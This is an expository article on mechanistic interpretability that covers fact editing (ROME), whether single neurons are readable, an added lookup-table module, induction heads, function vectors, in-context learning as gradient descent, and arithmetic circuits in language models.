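Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a model retrieves a particular fact. They ran each prompt three times through GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. In the first run, the model received "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicted "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the starting vectors for "Space Needle", which hid the subject and made "Seattle" much less likely. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carries the information that the noise removed. This method, which they call causal tracing, is a kind of activation patching.

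Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. When Meng and colleagues restored the contributions of feed-forward layers and attention separately at that token, the feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network look up properties of the subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

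They then tried to rewrite facts by changing the parameters of a single feed-forward layer, a method they named ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME uses a different idea of a key from Geva and colleagues. Here the key is the pattern of activity across all the layer's neurons, and the layer's second matrix, W, turns that pattern into an output. To move the Space Needle to Paris, Meng and colleagues first record the pattern k* that the name produces, averaged over 50 short random texts that end with it. Next they search for an output v* that would make the model complete the prompt with "Paris". They then change the matrix to

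Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

where C summarises the patterns that ordinary Wikipedia text produces in this layer, and Λ is proportional to the difference between v* and what W currently returns. With the right scaling, k* now produces exactly v*. For any other pattern k, the output changes by Λ times a single number, (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, which is small unless k resembles k*. The formula therefore overwrites one entry while disturbing the others as little as possible.

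The test used 7,500 false statements. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on essentially every edited prompt and on 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same, it preferred the correct answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. When one layer was given ordinary further training instead, the model preferred the new answer on 87.9% of paraphrases, but the correct answer on only 40.4% of prompts about similar subjects.

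The edits also affected text that the model wrote freely. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model described him working with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister. A store that matched exact wording could not do this. But the edits are very table-like in another way, because the model stores a fact under its subject. Changing the Space Needle's location does not change the model's answer about which landmark is in Seattle. This limit also matters for questions that reverse a fact or chain several facts together.

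### An edit can work where the fact is not stored

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing had found where facts are stored, as ROME's success seemed to confirm. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, they individually traced 652 facts that the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J already knew. Tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method normally edit. Some appeared to be in the first three layers and others in layers 16 to 20.

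Edits did not work best in the layers where tracing located the fact, as they should if tracing shows where to edit. In layer 6, ROME's usual target for this model, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result explained another 0.1%.

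Part of the reason may be that ROME works in nearly every layer. Its average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average, which left more for tracing to explain. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained.

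Their suggested explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough addition in one layer may override what several others contributed. They found this puzzling because earlier research had shown that rearranging a transformer's layers can badly damage it. Meng and colleagues had cited conflicting research and had guessed that any middle layer could hold any fact.

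Causal tracing shows where information about a fact is present during a forward pass, but this may not be where changing the parameters will alter the answer. Hase and colleagues do not conclude that the method is wrong. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of a stored entry at the edited location. Correcting a row in an ordinary table requires finding that row, but editing a language model may only add a second entry that outweighs the first. Hase and colleagues tested short English prompts on GPT-J and the smaller GPT-2 XL, so larger models could behave differently.

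### When a lookup has no further explanation

A team at Google DeepMind took on the narrower problem of fully explaining how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, looks up the sport played by each of 1,500 athletes. Using ablations, they isolated five feed-forward layers, with about 50,000 neurons in total, that could reliably map an athlete's name to the sport, but they could not work out how the layers did it. They then argued that the kind of explanation they wanted may not exist for pure memorisation.

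A microfeature describes one specific example, such as "is Michael Jordan", while a macrofeature applies to many examples, such as "first name is George". Explaining a circuit usually means breaking its computation into steps whose intermediate results represent macrofeatures.

In a pure memorisation task, no macrofeature helps to predict the answer. For example, knowing which team LeBron James plays for is little help in predicting which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. If a macrofeature did help, it would also help with examples the model had never seen, and the task would no longer be pure memorisation. The intermediate steps of a lookup therefore don't have to represent anything except arbitrary mixtures of individual cases. The researchers did find macrofeatures like "first name is George" in the five layers, but these came from earlier layers and did not explain how the model found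 the sport.

The network can always be described exactly as a sum of small lookup tables. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge, and some other number for each remaining athlete. That list is one such table, and the network's answer is the sum of 50,000 of them. Training has adjusted the tables until their sum is high for the right sport and low for the others.

The same description fits any network whose inputs come from a finite list, including one that has learned a perfectly general rule. So being able to write a network as a sum of lookup tables is no evidence that it has merely memorised its answers. The important question is whether a shorter description also works. If a neuron in an image model detects vertical edges on the left of a picture, "vertical edge" is a better description than a list of its outputs, and it applies to new pictures too. For a memorised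 fact, there may be no description shorter than the list.

Few real facts are as arbitrary as the argument requires. English plurals mostly follow a rule, and only exceptions like "children" need memorising. Even in the sports task, the last part of an athlete's name gives some clue to the sport. The Google DeepMind team calls such cases "memorisation with rules of thumb", and expects that researchers can find the rules but not explain the exceptions. The argument also applies only to the lookup itself. The retrieved fact, such as "plays basketball", is a meaningful feature that researchers can look for.

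### Can researchers read single neurons?

If each neuron is one entry in a memory, we should be able to say what the entry is about. For several years most researchers thought this was usually impossible because of superposition, which often makes a single neuron respond to several unrelated concepts (Barez et al.).

The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's internal activity from a few features chosen from a large set. It resembles a transcoder, but it reproduces the activity at one point instead of imitating a whole layer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compares 50 randomly chosen neurons in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with 50 randomly chosen sparse autoencoder features. On manual inspection, the neurons were much harder to interpret and typically became active in several unrelated contexts.

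In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with a standard set of automatic tests on five open models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The neurons scored in a similar range to the trained features on all the measures. In one test, a simple classifier had to detect a property such as sentiment from a few features. For a middle layer of the smaller Gemma model, it scored 0.846 with the autoencoder's features and 0.827 with the original neurons. But it also scored 0.798 with neurons from a network with random parameters, so a good score on this test is weak evidence of what a model has learned. They also found that most of a transcoder's features had no close match among the neurons of the layer it was imitating, so some of those features may not correspond to anything the original layer does.

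Support for reading neurons directly grew quickly in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of feed-forward neurons can be as small as circuits made of autoencoder features. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject, and small groups of neurons carried out the step from a city to the state it is in. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the original evidence for tangled neurons.

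Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In most current models f allows negative coefficients, which make the neuron subtract its value instead of adding it. In the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many jobs that seem unrelated grew out of one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how much weak activity one counts and what one regards as a single job.

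*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these ideas on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which splits each feed-forward layer into many small ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activity in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function or one far more important than the rest. AI agents wrote short descriptions of individual neurons, and a second model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. A harder test was to predict a neuron's strong activity token by token and replace the real activity with the predictions. This repaired 73% of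 the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

These results suggest that a minority of entries accounts for most of a layer's effect at any moment, but that minority can still be large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to prevent its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. The share falls as models get bigger. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it drops from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons still rises, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. A feed-forward layer is therefore not retrieving a single entry from a table.

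### Spread out but readable

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, proposed in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that much of the confusion comes from looking only at keys. Researchers usually describe a neuron by the text that activates it. Shone and Dunlap also looked at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs had not mentioned the name.

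By this criterion, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron can still contribute different concepts on different occasions, for example by switching between positive and negative activity, so this figure does not mean that 99% of neurons have only one meaning.

Shone and Dunlap read the outputs with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that it averages Jacobians, which record how small changes to one set of numbers affect another, over many positions in text. The lens can therefore allow for what later layers do to a neuron's output, whereas Geva and colleagues applied the final matrix directly. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This makes it more likely that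 Geva and colleagues' poor results in the lower layers came partly from how they read those layers.

Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, so most facts were spread across many neurons, like the entries in the sports task. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact.

This does not refute Google DeepMind's argument. "John" is the result of a lookup, and reading it in a neuron's output does not explain why that neuron's key matches a password cracker. The only explanation may be that the training text paired the two. But the finding does rule out, at least for the facts examined, the bleaker possibility that a fact is spread over neurons whose individual contributions all look like noise.

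Other work finds the part of a network that stores knowledge harder to read. *Darkness Visible* (2026) examines a single feed-forward layer of GPT-2 and identifies 27 neurons with clear roles in controlling how the layer processes its input. About 3,040 others hold knowledge in a form that is hard to read one neuron at a time. The disagreement could be due to the choice of model, since GPT-2 is small and old and Cammarata argues that newer models are easier to read, but it could also be due to differences in method.

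How a model stores a fact matters in practice. Shone and Dunlap's companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), examines "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This fits what Hase and colleagues suspected about edits, that a new entry can outweigh an old one without erasing it.

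### Adding a real table

Engineers can also give a model an actual lookup table and see what changes, as Cheng, Tian and colleagues at the AI company DeepSeek and Peking University did in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026). They began with the observation that an ordinary transformer uses several layers to recognise a familiar name. In one earlier experiment, a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented only the country Wales in its first layers, then a royal title, and Diana herself only at layer 6. A table could return something useful about a common phrase in one step.

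The Engram module uses the last two tokens and the last three tokens as keys. It first merges tokens that differ only in details like capital letters, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 by 23%. That still leaves nearly 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences, too many to give each its own row, so Engram uses a hash function, a fixed formula that turns each sequence into a row number. Different sequences sometimes share a row. To reduce the errors this causes, Engram looks up each sequence eight times with different formulas and joins the results.

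The rows are learned during training, but afterwards the same tokens always return the same vector, whatever the rest of the text is about. A gate then compares that vector with the current residual stream and produces a number between 0 and 1, which multiplies the vector before the network adds it to the stream. If the entry does not fit the context, the number is close to zero and little of the vector is added. So even this table, with its exact row numbers and fixed contents, is not much use without a graded match to the context.

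Cheng and colleagues compared two mixture-of-experts models with the same training data, total size (26.7 billion parameters) and number of parameters used per token (3.8 billion). In one, they removed 17 of the 72 experts that the model chooses between in each layer and used the freed parameters for a table with 5.7 billion parameters.

| Test | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
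| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts about people, places and works) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

Adding the table improved reasoning most and hardly changed scores on PopQA, which tests plain facts. This suggests that the table doesn't work mainly as an encyclopaedia. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that the table frees the early layers from putting familiar phrases together, which leaves more of the network for everything else. Two measurements support this explanation. With the logit lens, the early layers of the model with the table were closer to its final prediction than those of the model without it. On the last tokens of names, the first model's activity at layer 5 most resembled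 the second model's at about layer 12. Both measurements only compare activity, so they don't prove that freeing the early layers caused the better scores.

The table also helped with long texts, even though it stores only phrases of two or three tokens. Cheng and colleagues compared models with and without the table, matched for prediction error, on finding several separate items hidden in a long passage. Accuracy was 84.2% without the table and 97.0% with it. They think attention has more capacity for distant text when the table handles nearby words.

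In smaller experiments, the researchers varied the split of a fixed parameter budget between experts and the table. Prediction error was lowest when the table received 20–25% of the parameters that are idle on any given token. Giving the table much more made the model worse because it replaced experts whose output depends on context. The table's longest key is three tokens, so it can store an entry for "Princess of Wales", but the rest of the network still has to determine from the surrounding text whether the phrase refers to Diana.

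## When a model learns from examples in the prompt, is it retrieving or optimising?

Feed-forward layers, like the Engram table, hold what a model learned in training. Language models can also use information that first appears in the prompt. A model that reads "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" will usually continue with "late". Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's parameters don't change, so whatever it learns from the examples exists only in its internal activity.

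The model might be retrieving, either by copying from the prompt or by using the examples to identify a task it learned in training. It might also be optimising, which here means fitting a small model to the examples during the forward pass. Training would then have produced an optimiser inside the network, roughly what Hubinger and colleagues meant by a mesa-optimiser.

### How an induction head works

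An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. If a prompt consists of the invented words "blick dax fep blick", and each word is a single token, an induction head predicts "dax" next because it followed "blick" last time.

One head can't do this alone, because the residual stream at "dax" starts out with information about "dax" only. A previous-token head in an earlier layer first has to add the information that "blick" came just before.

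| | Previous-token head, working at "dax" | Induction head, working at the second "blick" |
|---|---|---|
| Query carries | The position just before this one | The current token, "blick" |
| Key carries | Each token's position | The token that came before each position |
| Best match | The first "blick" | "dax", because "blick" came before it |
| Value carries | The token found there, "blick" | The token found there, "dax" |
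| Effect | Adds "the previous token was blick" to the residual stream at "dax" | Raises the logit for "dax" |

Induction heads perform a lookup, with keys and values much like those of a feed-forward layer, but the entries come from the prompt and aren't kept after it. The procedure is the same for any two tokens, so it can work for a pair that never occurred together in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) write in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads are "not memorizing a fixed table of n-gram statistics".

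This generality may have limits. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) analyses a simplified two-layer transformer mathematically. With one common way of representing positions, the model's previous-token head learned to respond only to tokens that appeared in training, so a token absent from training would not trigger the mechanism. The mechanism is therefore more likely to work on a new pair of familiar tokens than on a new token.

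### How much do induction heads explain?

Researchers at Anthropic first described induction heads in 2021, in models with two layers and no feed-forward parts. Olsson and colleagues then proposed that these heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in models of any size. The team measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

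"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training and measured how much better they predicted tokens late in the context than early in it. In every model with more than one layer, this gap grew abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error), and induction heads formed at the same time. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed no such jump. Altering the attention mechanism so that each key could include information from the previous token made one-layer models improve too.

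The new ability also caused new mistakes. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. After the jump, models were worse at predicting "Potter" there because they predicted "Dursley" again. An induction head follows a general procedure, but that procedure relies on the heuristic that text repeats itself.

Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small models without feed-forward layers, which eliminated almost all of the models' in-context learning. They did not run this test on their large models, so their evidence there is mostly correlational. The 2025 paper *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* reports removing all the induction heads from three language models that were predicting artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then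 performed at chance. The model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance, so it must have had some other method.

Some induction heads also match text that is similar but not identical. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that copied random tokens and also helped to translate between English, French and German. Another head worked on lists such as "June grape: 1, blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the same type as the current line, even if they shared no words with it.

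Copying a meaning is harder than copying a token, because a word can have different numbers of tokens in different languages. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that separate heads specialise in copying meanings. Token-level induction heads attend to the next token to be copied, while concept-level heads attend to the end of the next word, where information about the whole word tends to collect. To identify the concept-level heads, the researchers transplanted each head's output at the position just before a word into another run and checked whether the word's second token became more likely. For token-level heads, they used random tokens and checked the next token instead.

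They then removed each kind of head from Llama-2-7B. Without its token-level heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate lists of words. When they asked it to repeat a sentence by Nabokov, it paraphrased instead. Without its concept-level heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy text exactly. Two other models behaved similarly, though the results for a fourth, Pythia-6.9B, were less clear.

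### Finding a fact in a long document

Induction heads rely on a repeated pattern, but a question about a long report may share few words with the passage that answers it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that handle this case. They hid an unrelated sentence in a long text, such as a tip that San Francisco is best enjoyed with a sandwich in Dolores Park, and then asked about it. Each time the model wrote a token from the hidden sentence, they checked whether a head attended most strongly to that token in the hidden sentence. The head's score was the fraction of the sentence's tokens for which it did so, so nine tokens out of ten would give 0.9.

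In models from four families, only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1 on average. Wu and colleagues call these retrieval heads. When they disabled the top 50 in each model, scores on the hidden-sentence test fell below 50%, while disabling random heads had much less effect. The models still wrote fluently but made up answers, such as recommending a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. *From Interpretability to Performance*, a January 2026 paper on improving long-context models, still uses this test to find retrieval heads.

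Disabling retrieval heads in one Mistral model also reduced its scores on questions about recent news articles, by up to 23.1%. It hardly affected scores on exam and mathematics questions when the model answered immediately, but lowered them substantially when the model wrote out its reasoning first. Wu and colleagues suggest that immediate answers come mainly from knowledge in the feed-forward layers, while written reasoning requires the model to repeatedly refer back to the question and its own earlier steps.

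### Retrieving a task

Copying doesn't explain how a model answers "early" with "late" when "late" is nowhere in the prompt. The model might instead use the examples to identify which task to do. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found a compact internal signal that specifies the task.

The researchers first ran GPT-J on many prompts with correct examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and recorded each attention head's average output. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompts no longer showed what the task was. On these shuffled prompts, they replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average and measured how much more likely the right answer became. Ten of the model's 448 heads had the largest effects across many tasks. The sum of these ten heads' average outputs on a task is that task's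 function vector.

To test these vectors, the researchers added them to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network, on prompts that contained a word but no examples. They used only questions the model could answer when given ten examples. Across six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the much larger Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. With the opposites vector added, GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of the word 67.7% of the time, up from 0.3%.

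A function vector triggers a task but does not perform it. Adding one near the end of the network had little effect, which suggests that later layers have to carry out the task. Todd and colleagues compare the vector with a reference to a function in a computer program. In this form of retrieval, the model uses the examples to pick out a procedure it learned in training.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads, which copy earlier text, with the heads that carry function vectors. They removed each kind from 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters and measured how accurately the models did a task after ten examples. Removing the function-vector heads reduced accuracy more, and the difference was larger in bigger models. When they removed only induction heads that didn't also carry function vectors, the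 effect in models with more than a billion parameters was about the same as removing heads at random.

The apparent contradiction with Olsson and colleagues arises partly because the two groups measured different things. Copying names and phrases often helps a model predict the 500th token of an ordinary text, and Yin and Steinhardt confirmed that induction heads mattered more by that measure in most of the models they tested. Earlier researchers had also removed some heads that did both jobs and attributed all of the damage to the loss of copying.

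Induction heads may still help function vectors to develop. In the Pythia models, induction heads formed after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, while heads carrying function vectors appeared at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads started out as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt found none that changed in the other direction. They speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, gives training a starting point for the more useful function vectors.

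### How an attention layer can take a gradient step

A model could have learned opposites, capitals and French translations in training. To test whether a network can learn a new rule from the prompt, researchers therefore use randomly generated rules. A common choice is linear regression, where each example is a pair of numbers (x, y) and the network has to work out how y depends on x.

Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), and suppose the network has to predict y when x is 3. Gradient descent would fit the rule y = wx by starting with a guess for w and adjusting it to reduce the squared error

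L(w) = ½ [(w × 1 − 2)² + (w × 2 − 4)²]

The slope of this error is (w − 2) × 1 + (2w − 4) × 2. If w starts at 0, the slope is −2 − 8 = −10. One step of gradient descent subtracts the slope times a step size, here 0.2, so the new weight is 0 − 0.2 × (−10) = 2. The prediction for x = 3 is then 2 × 3 = 6.

Linear attention, which is ordinary attention without the softmax, can produce the same answer. Each example's x is a key, its y is a value, and the new x is the query. The match scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. The values weighted by these scores sum to 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and if the layer's output matrix multiplies this by 0.2, the result is again 6.

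This works for any set of examples. Write w₀ for the starting weight, η for the step size and x* for the new input. The prediction after one gradient step is

w₀x* + η × Σ (yᵢ − w₀xᵢ) xᵢ x*

Gradient descent adds up the products (yᵢ − w₀xᵢ)xᵢ to get the change in the weight, then multiplies by x*. Attention multiplies each xᵢ by x* to get a match score, then adds up the values (yᵢ − w₀xᵢ), weighted by those scores. These are the same sum done in a different order. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives the general version, which also covers inputs and outputs that are lists of numbers.

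Leaving out the softmax changes the answer. With a softmax, the weights would be positive and sum to one, so the same keys and values could only give an answer between 2 and 4 (about 3.9 in this case).

Each additional layer can take another step. With a step size of 0.1, the first layer would move the weight to 1, the second to 1.5 and the third to 1.75, approaching 2. After each step, the layer also replaces the examples' y values with the remaining errors, which the next layer uses to compute its step.

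### Retrieval and optimisation can be the same calculation

The equivalence also holds in the other direction. In *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) point out that any linear layer trained by gradient descent is equivalent to its starting weights plus linear attention over every example it saw in training. The keys are the layer's past inputs and the values are the error signals it received. They note that the mathematics dates from the 1960s. So the same layer can be described accurately as both a store of examples and the product of an optimisation.

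Even copying can be described as a gradient step, as von Oswald and colleagues suggest for induction heads. In the sequence "blick dax fep blick", each token can be represented by a list of zeros with a single 1 in a position unique to that token, and treated as an input whose correct output is the next token. If a matrix starts with all zeros, one gradient step makes it record which token followed which. Multiplying this matrix by "blick" then returns "dax", scaled by the step size.

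There may therefore be no fact about whether a single attention layer is retrieving or optimising. Calling a network an optimiser is more informative if it improves its fit to the examples over several layers or adjusts its method to suit them.

### What small trained networks do

The construction shows that a transformer can take gradient steps, but training might produce something else. To check, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on regression problems, with a new random rule in every prompt. Its predictions almost exactly matched one step of gradient descent with the best fixed step size. After they corrected for an arbitrary difference in scale, its parameters also matched those of the construction. These matches are much stronger evidence of gradient descent than similar accuracy, which many algorithms could achieve.

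The layer also failed in the same way as gradient descent when the inputs were larger than in training. In the worked example, a step size of 0.2 was ideal because it equals 1 / (1² + 2²). If the examples are instead (2, 4) and (4, 8), the rule is still y = 2x, but one step of the same size moves the weight from 0 to 8, and the prediction for 3 is 24 instead of 6. The layer does not check whether its new weight fits the examples. It learned its step size in training, and that step size only suits problems like the ones it trained on.

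Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. Their behaviour matched a variant in which each layer also transforms the inputs to make the next step more effective. When the researchers supplied x and y as separate tokens, as an ordinary prompt would, a two-layer network learned to join them in its first layer, much as a previous-token head does, and take a gradient step in its second.

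In a follow-up paper, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences of number lists, with each sequence generated by its own hidden rule. This is closer to how language models train, because nobody marks out the examples for the network. They hypothesised that the network fits a small linear model to the sequence so far, by reducing the model's total squared error, and then applies that model to the latest item.

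They proved that a stack of linear attention layers can get as close as required to the best-fitting model. In the one-number case, the earlier layers would work out what to divide by. Dividing gives 10 / 5 = 2 for the first pair of examples and 40 / 20 = 2 for the larger pair, so the method no longer depends on a fixed step size. In the trained networks, a probe could read the previous item almost perfectly from the output of the first attention layer, as the theory requires. A probe can't show that later layers use this information, but the researchers also reported that the networks' predictions were consistent with gradient-based fitting across several layers.

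### Is this the kind of optimiser people worried about?

Language models differ from these networks in many ways. They predict words instead of continuous quantities, they use softmax attention, and their prompts rarely contain a clean set of examples generated by a linear rule. In the 2022 paper, von Oswald and colleagues also tested softmax attention and found that it matched their construction less well. They expected gradient descent to explain "a limited part of a complex process", and they limited their 2023 conclusions to the synthetic settings they studied. Evidence from function vectors suggests that language models often recognise a familiar task and so don't need to fit a new rule.

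Whether the small networks count as search-based optimisers depends on how many gradient steps they take. Several steps would qualify even under the narrow definition of search, because each step uses the errors of one candidate weight to find a better one. A single step from a fixed starting point barely qualifies. Solving directly for the best fit is more like solving simultaneous equations by elimination, which people who prefer the narrow definition do not count as search.

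Having an objective of this kind also falls far short of having a goal. The objective in the 2023 networks is to predict the sequence in the prompt with as little squared error as possible. The network does not choose between actions, and the objective does not refer to anything outside the prompt. The objective is also nearly the same as the one the developers used in training, which leaves little room for the mismatch that concerned Hubinger and colleagues. But Olsson and colleagues warned in 2022 that in-context learning would be an obvious way for hidden optimisation to occur in future models, whether or not it already did.

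### When a network stops memorising

The studies described so far found copying, task recognition and rule fitting in different networks, but Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that the same small network can learn different methods depending on its training data. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences made of ten symbols. Each sequence came from a Markov chain, a table of probabilities for the next symbol given the current one. They measured the diversity of the training data by K, the number of different chains in it.

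A network can predict these sequences in two main ways. It can generalise, by estimating probabilities from the current sequence, or memorise, by storing the training chains in its parameters and using the sequence to identify the right one. Memorising needs less of the sequence to make good predictions, but only generalising works on chains the network has never seen. Either method can use the frequency of each symbol or the more informative pairs of neighbouring symbols, which makes four strategies.

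| Strategy | How the network predicts | Attention pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising from frequencies | Uses how often each symbol has appeared | First layer spreads its attention across the sequence |
| Memorising, using frequencies | Identifies a stored chain from those frequencies | First layer spreads its attention across the sequence |
| Generalising from pairs | Counts what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol | First layer attends to the previous symbol; second layer attends to the symbols that followed those earlier occurrences |
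| Memorising, using pairs | Identifies a stored chain from neighbouring pairs | First layer attends to the previous symbol; second layer spreads its attention across the sequence |

All the networks began by generalising from frequencies. Those trained on fewer than about 94 chains went on to memorise, using frequencies at first and gradually switching to pairs. Those trained on more chains abruptly learned to generalise from pairs, and their second layer became a version of an induction head that averages over all earlier matches. The change to generalising from pairs was nearly all-or-nothing. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains from different random starting points, some formed the induction head early and others never did.

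When the number of training chains was between about 94 and a second threshold, the network generalised first and then drifted into memorising if training continued, because memorising gave better predictions on those chains. Gibson and colleagues estimate the second threshold at roughly 5,000 to 7,000 chains, depending on how they measure it. Above that threshold, they expect the network to keep generalising indefinitely.

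The two thresholds seem to have different causes. The lower one depends on which method develops first. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, whereas the induction head takes about the same time to form regardless. Slowing the induction head's learning roughly doubled the threshold, and making memorising easier by indicating which chain each sequence came from raised it about tenfold. The upper threshold appears to depend mainly on how many chains the second feed-forward layer can retrieve accurately.

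The memorising network has something very like a function vector. Its first layer turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector, and its second attention layer averages these vectors into one that identifies the chain. When Gibson and colleagues took the average from one chain's sequence and inserted it while the network was processing another chain's sequence, the network made predictions for the first chain. The second feed-forward layer evidently uses the vector to select which stored probabilities to apply.

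However, a network with spread-out attention in its second layer may be generalising rather than memorising. Gibson and colleagues also trained networks whose second layer had to attend equally to every position, which prevented it from forming an induction head. These networks still learned to generalise if the training data were diverse enough and the averaged vector was large enough to hold all 100 of a chain's probabilities. They worked out the probabilities directly from the average, using the same kind of circuit that other networks used to look up a stored chain.

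## Does a model that adds numbers follow an algorithm or many small rules?

It is easier to tell whether a language model uses the right method for arithmetic than for most of what people ask it, because arithmetic has agreed methods. Schoolchildren learn to add the columns from the right and carry, which works for numbers of any length. When a model completes "226 − 68 =" in a single forward pass, it could be running a similar algorithm, retrieving a memorised answer, or adding up the effects of many small rules.

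### A circuit made of small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J that do arithmetic. Each problem involved adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two numbers between 0 and 300. They kept only problems whose answer is a single token, so the model had to produce the whole answer at once.

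The researchers identified the important parts by patching activations between pairs of problems, such as "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =", one attention head or feed-forward layer at a time. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the later feed-forward layers produced the answer. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed twenty. When everything outside this circuit was set to its average activity, the circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer.

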